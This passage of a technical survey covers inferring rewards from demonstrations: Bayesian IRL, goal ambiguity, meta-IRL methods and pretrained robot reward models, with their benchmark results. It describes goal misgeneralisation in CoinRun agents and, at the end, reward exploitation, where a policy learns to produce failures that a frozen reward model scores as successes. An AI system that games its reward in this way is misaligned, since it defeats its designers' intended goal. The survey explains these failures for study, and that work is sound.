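The *prior* $P(R)$ is the probability of a reward before the learner has seen any demonstrations. The *likelihood* $P(D\mid R)$ is the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have acted as she did. A common choice is

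$$P(D\mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{\exp\left(\beta Q_R(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta Q_R(s,a')\right)},$$

where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ and then acts well, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

The three trips to the corner are equally likely under "reach red" and "reach the corner", so they don't change the relative probabilities of the two goals. Suppose someone then moves the ball to the upper left, (1, 5), and the demonstrator starts at (3, 5), halfway between the ball and its old corner. Suppose also that she moves towards her goal 95% of the time and directly away from it 5% of the time. If she moves left, that move is 19 times as likely under "reach red" as under "reach the corner", so even odds become 19 to 1, and the probability of "reach red" rises to 95%. A second move to the left raises it to 99.7%.

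The prior still matters. If the learner initially gives "reach red" a probability of only 1%, perhaps because its designer expected tasks about places, the first move raises this to 16% and the second to 78%.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used the same calculation to model how people understand each other's actions, and called it inverse planning. Their participants watched a character move through simple mazes with marked objects and judged what it was trying to reach. The model computed how a rational character would plan for each possible goal, and used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the movements. Its results were close to the participants' judgements. The researchers had to specify in advance what kinds of goals were possible, and compared versions in which the character had a single fixed goal, could change its goal, or could have subgoals.

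The answer depends heavily on the list of possible goals, as the original trips show. There are 70 shortest routes from (1, 1), 35 from (2, 1) and 15 from (3, 1). If the demonstrator has the plain goal of reaching the ball and picks one of these routes at random each time, the chance that she keeps to the bottom row and the right-hand column on all three trips is $1/(70\times35\times15)$, or about 1 in 37,000. The more specific goal "reach the ball along the bottom and then up the right-hand side" makes her trips practically certain. A Bayesian learner with both goals on its list will therefore favour the specific one, unless its prior favoured the plain one by more than about 37,000 to 1. If it favours the specific goal, it has inferred a reward for her route, and a policy trained on that reward will copy that route.

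This large number depends on her choosing a new route each time. If she picks a route once and sticks to it out of habit, the evidence for the specific goal is only about 70 to 1. So the learner needs a good model of how people act as well as a good list of goals. Skalse and Abate examined how wrong such a model can be before it misleads the learner. If the learner misjudges how random the demonstrator is, the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly in the same environment. If it misjudges her discount factor or the environment's dynamics, the inferred reward may not even identify the best policy.

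Learning a model of the demonstrator along with the reward doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate recount a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner that learns both and prefers simple explanations will always have degenerate ones available. One such explanation could be that the demonstrator wants to stay away from the ball and is extremely bad at it. Rolland and colleagues note that none of the methods for choosing between the rewards that fit, such as Bayesian IRL, guarantees finding the true one.

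### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The corner and the ball have a well-known counterpart in reinforcement learning, in which the reward was correct throughout training. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided hazards competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from a failure of skill.

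The score alone can hide the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a replication, the standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the moved coin in 59% of test levels, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the right will often bump into the coin on the way, and the standard agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

A little variety in training largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and then coped with coins anywhere. The method in *CoinRun* instead continues learning in the test levels, without reward information. Its agent turned back for coins in situations where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end of the level.

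These agents trained on the true reward and never saw a demonstration, so the experiments show that goal ambiguity can affect a policy even when the reward is correct. Further practice on levels with the coin moved would correct their policy, but a robot that has inferred "reach the corner" from demonstrations would only get better at reaching the corner.

### Which kinds of novelty each ambiguity affects

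| What is new | Does shaping ambiguity matter? | Does goal ambiguity matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes, if the demonstrations leave the reward open in the new cells |
| Layout | Only if it changes where moves lead, as a new wall does | Yes: was the goal the ball or the corner? |
| Appearance or object | No | Yes: was it the red thing or the round thing? |
| Dynamics | Yes | Only if the robot ends up in situations unlike the demonstrated ones |
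| Combination or order of known parts | No | Yes: was it blue before red, or left before right? |
| Member of a known task family | No | Yes, though the family narrows down the possible goals |
| Skill outside the family | No | Yes, and the right goal may not be on the list |

The entries for combinations, family members and skills assume that the robot performs the task under the same dynamics as the demonstrator. A robot with a different body would face shaping ambiguity in those cases too.

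Most of the theorems concern shaping ambiguity, but goal ambiguity is the bigger obstacle to learning from three demonstrations, because it affects almost every row. It is also the main reason a learned reward might stay close to behaviour already seen, since many of the goals that fit a few similar trips simply describe those trips. A person watching the robot go to the corner three times would probably guess it was after the ball, because she knows that people who steer robots usually care more about objects than corners. A learner can't get that expectation from the three trips, so a designer has to supply it or the learner has to acquire it from other tasks.

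## Inferring a new task's reward from related tasks

Demonstrations of other tasks can teach a learner what kinds of goals people tend to have. The learner can then use this knowledge to interpret three ambiguous trips, much as a person would. In meta-inverse reinforcement learning (meta-IRL), a system trains on demonstrations of many tasks so that it can later infer a new task's reward from one or a few demonstrations.

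### How earlier tasks narrow the choice

Suppose the robot has recordings of 18 earlier tasks. The objects moved between trips, so the recordings show whether the demonstrator was going to an object or a place, and in all 18 tasks it was an object. If the learner started with a uniform prior over how common object goals are, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of $(18+1)/(18+2)$, or 95%, that the next task is also about an object. The three trips to the corner fit both goals equally well, so they don't change this probability. Without the earlier tasks, the learner needed an extra demonstration with the ball moved to get from even odds to 95%.

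The same 18 tasks help much less against a goal that describes the route. If none of them involved a preferred route, the odds against one are 19 to 1, but the three trips favour "along the bottom and then up the right-hand side" by up to 37,000 to 1. Earlier recordings can also help by showing whether the demonstrator tends to stick to one route out of habit. If she does, the three trips favour the route goal by only about 70 to 1, which about 70 earlier tasks would offset.

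*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) is an early formal treatment of inferring rewards across several tasks. It uses a hierarchical Bayesian model in which the tasks' rewards share a prior, and the learner infers both the rewards and the prior. Later methods use neural networks and focus on inferring the reward for a task that was not in the training set.

### Starting a few steps from the reward

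Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, store what the earlier tasks have in common in the initial weights $\theta$ of a reward network. Their method, MandRIL, looks for initial weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on a few demonstrations lead to a good reward for a new task. Each round of training goes like this:

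1. The algorithm draws several training tasks and takes two separate sets of demonstrations from each.
2. For each task $\mathcal{T}$, it starts from $\theta$ and takes one or more gradient steps of size $\alpha$ on the first set, using the maximum-entropy objective. This gives task-specific weights $\phi_{\mathcal{T}}$.
3. It measures how improbable the second set is under the reward with weights $\phi_{\mathcal{T}}$.
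4. It adjusts $\theta$ to make the second sets more probable, summed over the tasks.

With a single step, the whole objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\mathcal{T}} L^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}}\left(\theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L^{\text{train}}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)\right),$$

where $L$ is the negative log-probability of the demonstrations. The initial weights don't have to describe any task well themselves. They only have to be a good place to start. Step 4 is expensive because the algorithm needs to know how the model's visits to each state would change if the reward changed. That derivative equals the covariance of the visits across the model's trips, and computing it requires known dynamics and a fairly small number of states.

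It may not be obvious how a starting point can favour the ball over the corner when the demonstrations don't. Take a reward with two parts,

$$R = a\,u\,[\text{on the ball}] + b\,v\,[\text{in the corner}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose training on earlier tasks has produced $a = 2$, $b = 0.1$ and $u = v = 0$. On the three trips, the ball is always in the corner, so both brackets receive the same signal $g$. One gradient step raises $u$ in proportion to $a$ and $v$ in proportion to $b$. The reward for the ball becomes $\alpha a^2 g = 4\alpha g$, and the reward for the corner becomes $\alpha b^2 g = 0.01\alpha g$, which is 400 times smaller. The demonstrations still can't distinguish the two goals, but the network now learns much faster about objects than about corners.

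Xu and his co-authors interpret this as a prior over rewards. For linear models, taking a few steps from $\theta$ is equivalent to finding the most probable weights under a bell-shaped prior centred on $\theta$. They acknowledge that this is only a rough approximation for deep networks.

MandRIL was tested in two simulated settings. The first is a map of 400 cells with three pictured objects. The agent should reach one object, avoid the other two, and prefer dirt to grass. The reward network receives only the image as input. The test tasks used new combinations of objects or, in a harder version, objects that no training task had included. After adapting to demonstrations in one layout, the network had to score a different layout of the same objects. With only a few demonstrations, MandRIL did substantially better than every alternative in both versions. Learning the reward from scratch matched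 it with about 20 demonstrations.

In the second setting, an agent in simulated houses either walks to an object or place (navigation) or fetches an object and takes it somewhere else (pick-and-place). There were 1,004 training tasks, and each test task came with five demonstrations. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Pick-and-place, training houses | Pick-and-place, new houses | Navigation, training houses | Navigation, new houses |
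|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 12.0 |
| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4 | 48.1 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Reward pretrained for average performance | 37.3 | 38.3 | 83.7 | 89.7 |
| MandRIL before it sees the demonstrations | 6.0 | 4.3 | 35.3 | 34.6 |
| MandRIL | 52.3 | 56.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |

The fourth row, a control without demonstrations, shows that most of MandRIL's success came from the five demonstrations. The related tasks contributed less, adding 8 to 10 percentage points over learning from scratch on pick-and-place and 1 to 3 on navigation. Learning from scratch is unusually strong here because the learner knows the layout of the whole house and trains on the view from every position in it, about 2,258 images per house. Ordinary pretraining, which trains a reward to work well on average across tasks, did worse than no pretraining.

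### A hidden variable for the task

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) represent the task by a hidden variable $m$. For a new task, their method, PEMIRL, infers a value of $m$ from one demonstration and gives it to a reward function that all the tasks share. The weights of the reward network don't change. On the grid, $m$ might end up encoding which colour to drive to, although nobody tells the system that the tasks differ by colour. The training demonstrations are mixed together, without task labels.

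The system has three networks. An inference network $q_\psi(m\mid\tau)$ estimates $m$ from a trip $\tau$, a reward network $f_\theta(s,a,m)$ scores moves for a given $m$, and a policy $\pi_\omega(a\mid s,m)$ acts. Training repeats these steps:

1. The inference network estimates $m$ for each demonstration in a batch.
2. The policy makes trips, with one of these values of $m$ held fixed during each trip.
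3. The algorithm adjusts the inference and reward networks to make it easier to recover $m$ from the policy's trips.
4. It adjusts the reward network, through an AIRL discriminator that also receives $m$, to distinguish the demonstrator's moves from the policy's.
5. It improves the policy by reinforcement learning on the resulting reward.

The objective for the reward and inference networks is

$$\max_{\theta,\psi}\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{p(m)}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_E(\tau\mid m)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\tau\mid m)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{m\sim p(m),\;\tau\sim p_\theta(\tau\mid m)}\left[\log q_\psi(m\mid\tau)\right],$$

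where $p_E$ is the distribution of the demonstrator's trips, $p_\theta$ is the distribution of trips that the reward predicts, and $p(m)$ describes how common each task is. The first term is maximum-entropy IRL carried out separately for each value of $m$. The second is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information between $m$ and the trips, which measures how much a trip reveals about $m$. The algorithm can't easily sample from $p_\theta$, but under deterministic dynamics a fully trained AIRL policy produces the same distribution, so the policy's own trips can replace the samples.

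Without the second term, the networks could ignore $m$. Suppose half the demonstrations go to red and half to blue. A reward that values both colours equally for every $m$ predicts this mixture of trips. If the inference network also picks $m$ at random, the demonstrations paired with each value of $m$ are the same mixture, and the first term reaches its best value. The system would then have no way to use a new demonstration, which is the failure that Yin and colleagues found in other forms of meta-learning. The second term penalises this solution. The best possible value of $\log q_\psi$ is $\log\tfrac12 \approx -0.69$ when trips carry no information about which of two equally likely tasks they belong to, and 0 when each trip identifies its task. Training therefore favours a reward that produces red-seeking trips for one value of $m$ and blue-seeking trips for the other.

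Yu and colleagues checked this by removing the mutual-information term. In a maze where they moved a wall after the demonstration, a policy trained on the full method's reward had an average return of −14.1, compared with −39.2 without the term (closer to zero is better). In their main experiments, they report −9.0 for the full method on what appears to be the same maze, so results vary between set-ups, but by much less than the effect of removing the term.

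In three of the four simulated domains, a task is a goal position for a point in a maze, an object that an arm sweeps, or a mug that an arm pushes. The system trained on 100 positions and was tested on 30 others, with a single demonstration of each. In the fourth domain, an "ant" walks forwards or backwards. These are the only two tasks, so a test there can use a new demonstration but not a new task. The table shows average returns for the maze and the ant.

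| Method | Maze with a new goal | Maze with a new goal and a moved wall | Ant with two front legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 | 331 |
| Cloned policy that receives $m$ | −6.7 | −28.6 | −28 |
| PEMIRL's policy, without further practice | −7.4 | −28.9 | −47 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | Not reported | −9.0 | 153 |

With unchanged dynamics, PEMIRL's policy did about as well as the cloned policy in the maze and at pushing the mug, somewhat better at sweeping (−74 against −89), and far better on the intact ant (846 against 219). A variant of GAIL that also received $m$ reached 872 on the intact ant, so that gain doesn't require a reusable reward. The reusable reward helped when the wall moved or the ant lost the use of its legs, because a new policy could train on it. PEMIRL's reward network uses the state-only form from AIRL, which removes most of the shaping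 ambiguity. On the disabled ant, the new policy earned about 46% of the expert's return, close to the 41% that Fu and colleagues reached with a reward for a single task. Training the new policy in the maze took about 5.4 million steps, against 4 million with the true reward.

*SMILe*, by Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, presents a third method from the same year. It gives an encoded set of demonstrations to both the discriminator and the policy, and the policy then performs a new task without further practice. In one test, a simulated "half-cheetah" trained on running speeds spaced 0.1 apart and then had to match speeds halfway between them. With four demonstrations per training task, SMILe missed the target speed by 0.18 on average, while a cloned policy with the same encoder missed it by 0.93. In another test, the bodies of simulated walkers differed in their dynamics. Given one demonstration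 by an expert with the new dynamics, SMILe earned a return of about 3,100, compared with 1,290 for cloning. Matching the demonstrator's states therefore seems to help in few-shot learning across tasks for the same reason it helps with a single task.

### From seen behaviour to a seen family

The tests combine novelty relative to the target demonstrations with novelty relative to earlier training.

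| Test | New relative to the target demonstrations | New relative to earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MandRIL, map with objects | Layout | Combination of objects, or the objects themselves |
| MandRIL, houses | Starting position | Combination of object and place, or the house |
| PEMIRL, maze | Starting position, and sometimes the dynamics (a moved wall) | Goal position |
| PEMIRL, disabled ant | Dynamics | Nothing about the goal |
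| SMILe, running speed | Little | Speed, between training values |
| SMILe, walkers | Little | Dynamics |

None of these tests requires a skill outside the family. Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks. PEMIRL's definition of success includes this assumption. For a task $m'$ drawn from $p(m)$ and an $\hat m$ inferred from a demonstration of that task, the method succeeds if the learned reward $f(s,a,\hat m)$ and the true reward $r(s,a,m')$ have the same optimal policies. The definition doesn't cover tasks that $p(m)$ never produces. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same assumption, as does *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025), which applies the approach to large populations of agents.

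The assumption explains why the narrow claim fails for these methods while the broad claim largely holds. The narrow claim assumed that the learner's only information about the demonstrator comes from recordings of the target task, so any signal about other behaviour is accidental. When the learner also has recordings of related tasks, the signal is no longer accidental within that family of tasks. For example, if a robot has been shown people driving to red, blue and green things from all over the grid, it can reasonably reward a direct trip to a yellow thing from (2, 4), even if no yellow demonstration started there.

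The difficulty takes a different form when the new task is outside the family of training tasks. Suppose every training task rewarded being close to some cell, with $m$ standing for that cell, and the robot then watches someone patrol the edge of the grid. No value of $m$ represents this task. If the reward falls with the squared distance from the cell, the best fit is the middle, (3, 3), because the patrol spends equal time on every side. A robot trained on this reward would stay near the middle, which the patrol avoids.

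Xu's design is less rigid in principle, since enough gradient steps could move the reward network far from its starting point. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* (2020) argues that, for agents that learn from rewards, methods whose adaptation procedure is entirely learned generally struggle outside the training distribution, whereas gradient descent remains a sound way to improve there. But a learner that uses gradient descent to learn a task outside the training family gets less help from its starting point, and would presumably need about as many demonstrations as one that learns from scratch.

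These papers barely test how quickly performance falls on tasks outside the family, so the question is largely open for inferred rewards. Xu's tests go slightly beyond the training distribution by using new objects and houses, but the structure of the tasks is the same. There is more evidence on meta-reinforcement learning, where the learner receives the true reward. In *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) report that such policies often work well only on the exact distribution they trained on. They address this by training a set of policies for different amounts of shift and choosing among them at test time. A learner that infers the reward is unlikely to do better, because it has to infer the goal as well as learn to reach it.

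### Using recordings of tasks the robot cannot practise

In PEMIRL and SMILe, the learner practises every training task. But a robotics lab may have recordings of people cleaning many rooms without being able to rebuild those rooms. In *Generalize and Guide*, Liu and Zhang (2026) therefore study a learner that has a few demonstrations of the target task and many of related tasks, but can practise only in the target environment. Their method, MPG, builds its reward from a discriminator trained on all the tasks and a proximity function that guides the robot back when it strays.

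The discriminator $d(\tau, s, a)$ receives a whole demonstration $\tau$ together with a state and action, and estimates whether the action is what an expert would do in the task that $\tau$ shows. The algorithm trains it by reducing

$$\begin{aligned}L ={}& \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-d(\tau^i,s^i,a^i)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\left[\log d(\tau^i,s^j,a^j)\right]\\ &+ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\left[\log d(\tau,s,a)\right],\end{aligned}$$

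where $i$ and $j$ are tasks. This pushes $d$ towards 1 when the demonstration and the move come from the same task, and towards 0 when they come from different tasks or when the move is the robot's own. The related tasks are useful because each has 200 demonstrations in varied conditions. On the grid, the discriminator could learn from 200 trips to blue and 200 to green what "heading for the same thing as in the demonstration" looks like in many layouts, and then apply this to red after only three trips.

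The proximity function $p(s)$ estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. (Despite its name, it is larger for states further away.) The algorithm makes $p$ as large as possible on the states the robot visits, subject to two constraints:

$$p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta \quad\text{for every move the robot has made,}\qquad p(s_e)=0 \quad\text{for expert states } s_e.$$

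The number $\zeta$ is the cost of one step. Liu and Zhang compare the constrained maximisation to pulling apart two objects connected by several chains, where the distance between the objects can't exceed the length of the shortest chain. On the grid, (2, 4) is three moves from the nearest demonstrated cells, (2, 1) and (5, 4). Once the robot has tried a three-move path between (2, 4) and one of these cells, the constraints limit $p$ at (2, 4) to $3\zeta$, and the maximisation raises it to that value. In practice, a neural network represents $p$, and penalties replace the strict constraints.

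The list of expert states can grow during training. The discriminator scores how closely each of the robot's own moves resembles an expert's, and when a score exceeds 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the environment, the algorithm adds the corresponding state to the list. Without this step, the proximity function would lead the robot back to the demonstrated route, as GAIL does. Adding these states lets the robot also head for states that look good based only on the related tasks.

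The complete reward for a move is

$$\tilde R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\left[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $d(s_t,a_t)$ uses a demonstration of the target task. With the settings from the experiments, $\lambda=100$ and $\zeta=0.001$, a step towards expert states earns about 0.1, and a move that looks expert earns up to 1. If there is no discounting and $p$ stays fixed, the second part is potential shaping with $\Phi=-\lambda p$ and doesn't affect which policy is best. The discriminator then defines the task, and the proximity function only makes practice more efficient. This is only approximately true during training, because $p$ keeps changing.

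Liu and Zhang illustrate both parts in a small grid world much like the one with the ball. Each of the four tasks is to reach a different corner, and the learner gets one demonstration for the target corner and 200 for each of the others. The trained discriminator gives high rewards on some routes to the target corner that the demonstration didn't use, including the cells directly above the corner, and the proximity function fills in a smooth slope elsewhere. So the reward generalised beyond the target demonstration before any policy had trained on it.

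### Results on nine tasks

The main experiments cover nine simulated tasks: a maze, block stacking, and seven robot-arm tasks from a benchmark called FactorWorld. The learner received two target demonstrations for the maze, 25 for stacking, and between 2 and 25 for each arm task (five for opening a drawer, for example), so the term "few-shot" fits the harder tasks only loosely. The recordings of related tasks covered three other goals in the maze, three other pairs of coloured blocks, and ten other arm tasks.

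MPG succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average. The best alternative overall, a cloned policy that takes a demonstration as input, succeeded in 40.7%. GAIL reached 35.9%, AIRL trained on all the tasks 26.1%, DVD (a reward model trained in advance on several tasks) 14.6%, and PEMIRL 11.0%. The next table compares MPG with the best of the nine alternatives on each task. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs.

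| Task | MPG | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94.1 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.8 (goal proximity) |
| Block stacking | 61.6 ± 19.9 | 25.9 ± 43.9 (GAIL) |
| Opening a drawer | 94.1 ± 2.2 | 66.4 ± 23.0 (cloned Transformer) |
| Locking a door | 57.6 ± 31.8 | 52.0 ± 16.7 (demonstration-conditioned cloning) |
| Unlocking a door | 78.6 ± 22.0 | 61.4 ± 20.1 (demonstration-conditioned cloning) |
| Sliding a plate back | 63.9 ± 23.7 | 35.5 ± 21.4 (GAIL) |
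| Opening a door | 97.0 ± 1.1 | 50.2 ± 34.1 (GAIL) |
| Pulling a lever | 93.2 ± 3.0 | 52.2 ± 45.1 (GAIL) |
| Pressing a button past a wall | 90.5 ± 5.8 | 69.0 ± 25.6 (demonstration-conditioned cloning) |

MPG had the best average on eight tasks, leading the next-best method on each by a mean of 24.7 percentage points. The intervals are wide and overlap on six of the eight, so the result for any one task is uncertain, especially for locking a door. Even so, the same method would be unlikely to come first eight times by chance.

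More target demonstrations helped up to a point. Performance on locking a door rose as the number increased from 5 to 25. Five demonstrations were enough for 80% success on pressing the button, while stacking and sliding the plate levelled off early at around 60%. With 200 demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks, and plain cloning, GAIL and SQIL (a method that rewards demonstrated moves with 1 and others with 0) averaged 70%. Liu and Zhang write in their appendix that MPG no longer has a clear advantage in this setting. MPG therefore seems to help mainly by compensating for missing demonstrations.

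Adding more related tasks had a limited effect. For block stacking, performance improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not when it rose to eight. For pulling the lever, extra tasks made almost no difference. Removing all the related tasks reduced performance, usually to about the level of the proximity function alone, which suggests that the discriminator contributes little without them.

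### How far the comparison goes

PEMIRL's 11.0% is weak evidence about PEMIRL. It had the same amount of training as the other methods but had to spread it across all the tasks. In their own experiments, Yu and colleagues needed about 32 million training steps for their maze alone. The other methods also started from a cloned policy, which PEMIRL couldn't do because its policy needs the hidden variable as input. Liu and Zhang included the target task in PEMIRL's training, so the comparison doesn't test whether it can generalise to a held-out task. The comparison shows that PEMIRL learns a single task inefficiently, but its designers didn't build it for that purpose.

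GAIL is a fairer comparison because it received the same demonstrations and practice, but it treated the related demonstrations as examples of what not to do. This probably penalised some useful moves, since reaching for a block is correct whichever block comes next. Liu and Zhang also tried using the related demonstrations as positive examples, and that version wasn't competitive either.

These tests are new mostly in their layout and starting state. Objects, tables and arms start in different positions, and distracting objects appear. MPG also practises under this variation in the target environment before its test. The results contradict the narrow claim, because no demonstration shows what to do in most of these situations, but they are not evidence that MPG can learn something outside its task family. In the stacking test, the robot puts a purple block on a blue one, and the related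 tasks include putting purple on green and black on blue, so the target is a new combination of familiar parts. The arm tasks are somewhat further apart. The robot learns to open a drawer, and the 18 tasks from which Liu and Zhang drew the related ones include closing a drawer.

### Is a reward harder to infer than a policy?

Because the cloned policies performed well, Liu and Zhang conclude that inferring a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly when there are few demonstrations and a lot of variation. Practice on a poor reward can apparently make a policy worse than no practice. On opening the drawer, a policy cloned from the target demonstrations succeeded 30.5% of the time, while GAIL, which started from a cloned policy and practised on its learned reward, ended at 17.7%.

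A plausible reason is that a cloned policy can do reasonably well by choosing good actions near the demonstrated states, while a reward has to be right in every state the robot reaches during practice. Reinforcement learning also searches for states where the reward is too high. In the same experiments, DVD's policy learned to exploit errors in the reward. Villin and colleagues' results, in which cloning beat rewards learned under a single set of dynamics, also fit this explanation.

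But the remark is too general. In the simulated houses, Xu and colleagues found that a reward learned from scratch with five demonstrations gave 42.4% success at pick-and-place, compared with 0.4% for cloning. Their learner had access to the dynamics and could plan over the whole house, so it didn't have to discover the consequences of its reward by trial and error. In Liu and Zhang's own tests, cloning did better than GAIL at drawers, locks and buttons, but worse at unlocking doors, sliding plates and stacking blocks.

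MPG itself is the best counterexample, since it learns a reward from the same recordings and succeeds about twice as often as the best cloned policy. More accurately, a reward is hard to infer from a few demonstrations unless related tasks show how to score unfamiliar situations. Even then, MPG's reward falls short of what Ng and Russell hoped for. It is learned together with one policy, which takes a lot of practice in the target environment. It can't be used to train a new policy from scratch, so another robot would have to repeat the whole process.

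## Reward models trained in advance on many tasks

MPG has to relearn its reward for every target task, together with the policy that uses it. An alternative is to train one reward model on many tasks, freeze it, and apply it to each new task. The model receives the robot's camera recording and a description of the task, and returns a score. The description can be a video of a person, a few demonstrations, or a sentence such as "close the drawer". Most of the inference then happens during training, and the description only has to identify one of the tasks that the model can score.

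### Comparing two videos

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, proposed an early model of this kind, the domain-agnostic video discriminator (DVD). It estimates the probability $R$ that two videos show the same task. Each training example consists of a video $d_i$, another video $d_i'$ of the same task, and a video $d_j$ of a different one, and training maximises

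$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log R(d_i,d_i') + \log\left(1-R(d_i,d_j)\right)\right].$$

For a new task, a person films herself doing it once, and the model scores the robot by how similar a video of the robot's attempt is to hers.

Most of the videos show people, because these are much easier to get than videos of robots. The human videos come from Something-Something-V2, a public collection of 220,837 short clips in 174 categories of action. But about half of the videos in each training batch show a robot, so the network has to learn that a hand and a gripper can be doing the same thing.

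To test new tasks in simulation, the researchers trained DVD on robot videos of opening a drawer, moving an object from right to left, and touching nothing, along with human videos of up to 12 tasks. The test tasks were closing the drawer, turning a tap to the right, and pushing a cup away from the camera. The robot used a video-prediction network to forecast the results of many action sequences, then carried out the sequence whose forecast received the highest score from DVD. No policy was trained on the reward. The table shows success rates in per cent.

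| Reward or policy | Close drawer | Turn tap | Push cup | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 20 | 9 | 32 | 20 |
| Cloned policy that receives the video | 0 | 45 | 1 | 15 |
| DVD, robot videos only | 67 | 1 | 30 | 33 |
| DVD with 3 human tasks | 66 | 19 | 40 | 42 |
| DVD with 6 human tasks | 59 | 17 | 56 | 44 |
| DVD with 9 human tasks | 58 | 53 | 55 | 55 |
| DVD with 12 human tasks | 32 | 49 | 57 | 46 |

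Without human videos, DVD sent the arm to the drawer whatever the task was. Human videos of unrelated tasks corrected this, although the benefit didn't grow steadily with their number. Human videos also helped on a real arm. After training on pushing things from left to right, the robot had to push something from right to left in an unfamiliar scene. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with human videos of six tasks, 6 without any, and 5 with random actions.

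These tasks were only partly new to the system. The network that compares videos had not trained on any of them, but its input came from a frozen video encoder that Chen and colleagues had pretrained on all of Something-Something-V2, including categories that match the test tasks. The system had therefore trained on videos of people, but not robots, doing these tasks. The result counts against the narrow claim, because one human video was enough for a task no robot had demonstrated, but it is compatible with the broad claim.

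### Predicting progress

DVD gives one score to a stretch of video. More recent models estimate how far the robot has got at each moment, which tells a policy more about which of its actions helped. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, use the clock as a measure of progress. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, they label frame $t$ with progress $t/T$. If $z$ is the instruction and $o_{1:t}$ are the frames so far, training reduces

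$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t},z)^2,$$

where $o^{\text{other}}$ is a video of some other task and should get zero throughout.

A model trained only on successes could learn that the score always goes up. To prevent this, the method also plays parts of the videos backwards. If a video of a robot picking up a cup runs to the moment of the grasp and then reverses, it looks as if the robot has dropped the cup, so the labels fall. If a video of the eight-move trip on the grid runs forward for four moves and back for two, the labels after each move are 1/8, 2/8, 3/8, 4/8, 3/8 and 2/8.

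For the simulated tests, the researchers trained ReWiND on five demonstrations of each of 20 tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and on about 356,000 robot recordings from the public Open X-Embodiment collection. They held out 17 Meta-World tasks that look like the training tasks but require different motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it. In successful videos of the held-out tasks, the correlation between ReWiND's score and time was 0.83, against 0.64 for the best alternative. In ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, its rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82, against 0.47.

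Policies then practised eight unseen tasks using this reward, without any demonstrations of them. After 100,000 steps, they succeeded 79% of the time (an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results), about twice as often as policies trained with the next-best reward model. A policy that received only a bonus for success almost never succeeded. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Two of those tasks were in the training data. The other three added clutter, a new arrangement that required new actions, or an unfamiliar wording.

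Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, address the shortage of failures differently, by keeping the video of a successful attempt and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a cup on a plate becomes a failed attempt at putting it in a bowl. They also cut successful videos short to get examples of partial progress. The resulting models, built on general vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, take a video of a whole attempt and score it from 1 to 5.

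The two models ranked first and fourth of 22 on a benchmark of 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot, with labels that people had checked. None of the 22 did well across all tasks. When a real robot practised using the larger model's scores, it succeeded more often than with scores from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, but less often than with scores from people. The benchmark comes from the same collections of recordings as the training data, so the ranking mainly measures accuracy on new recordings rather than on new tasks, which ReWiND tested with 17 held-out tasks.

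### How a policy exploits a frozen reward

Suppose a reward model rejects 99% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent from one kind of failure to the next. A robot that tries 100 different ways of failing has a 63% chance of finding one that the model scores as a success. With 1,000 ways, the chance is over 99.99%. Reinforcement learning then makes the robot repeat whatever scored well, so most of its attempts soon become failures that the model scores as successes, even though the model still rejects 99% of the failures in its original test set. This is *reward exploitation*, also called reward hacking. Like the covariate shift that affects cloned policies, it involves states the model didn't train on, but here training pushes the policy towards the model's errors.

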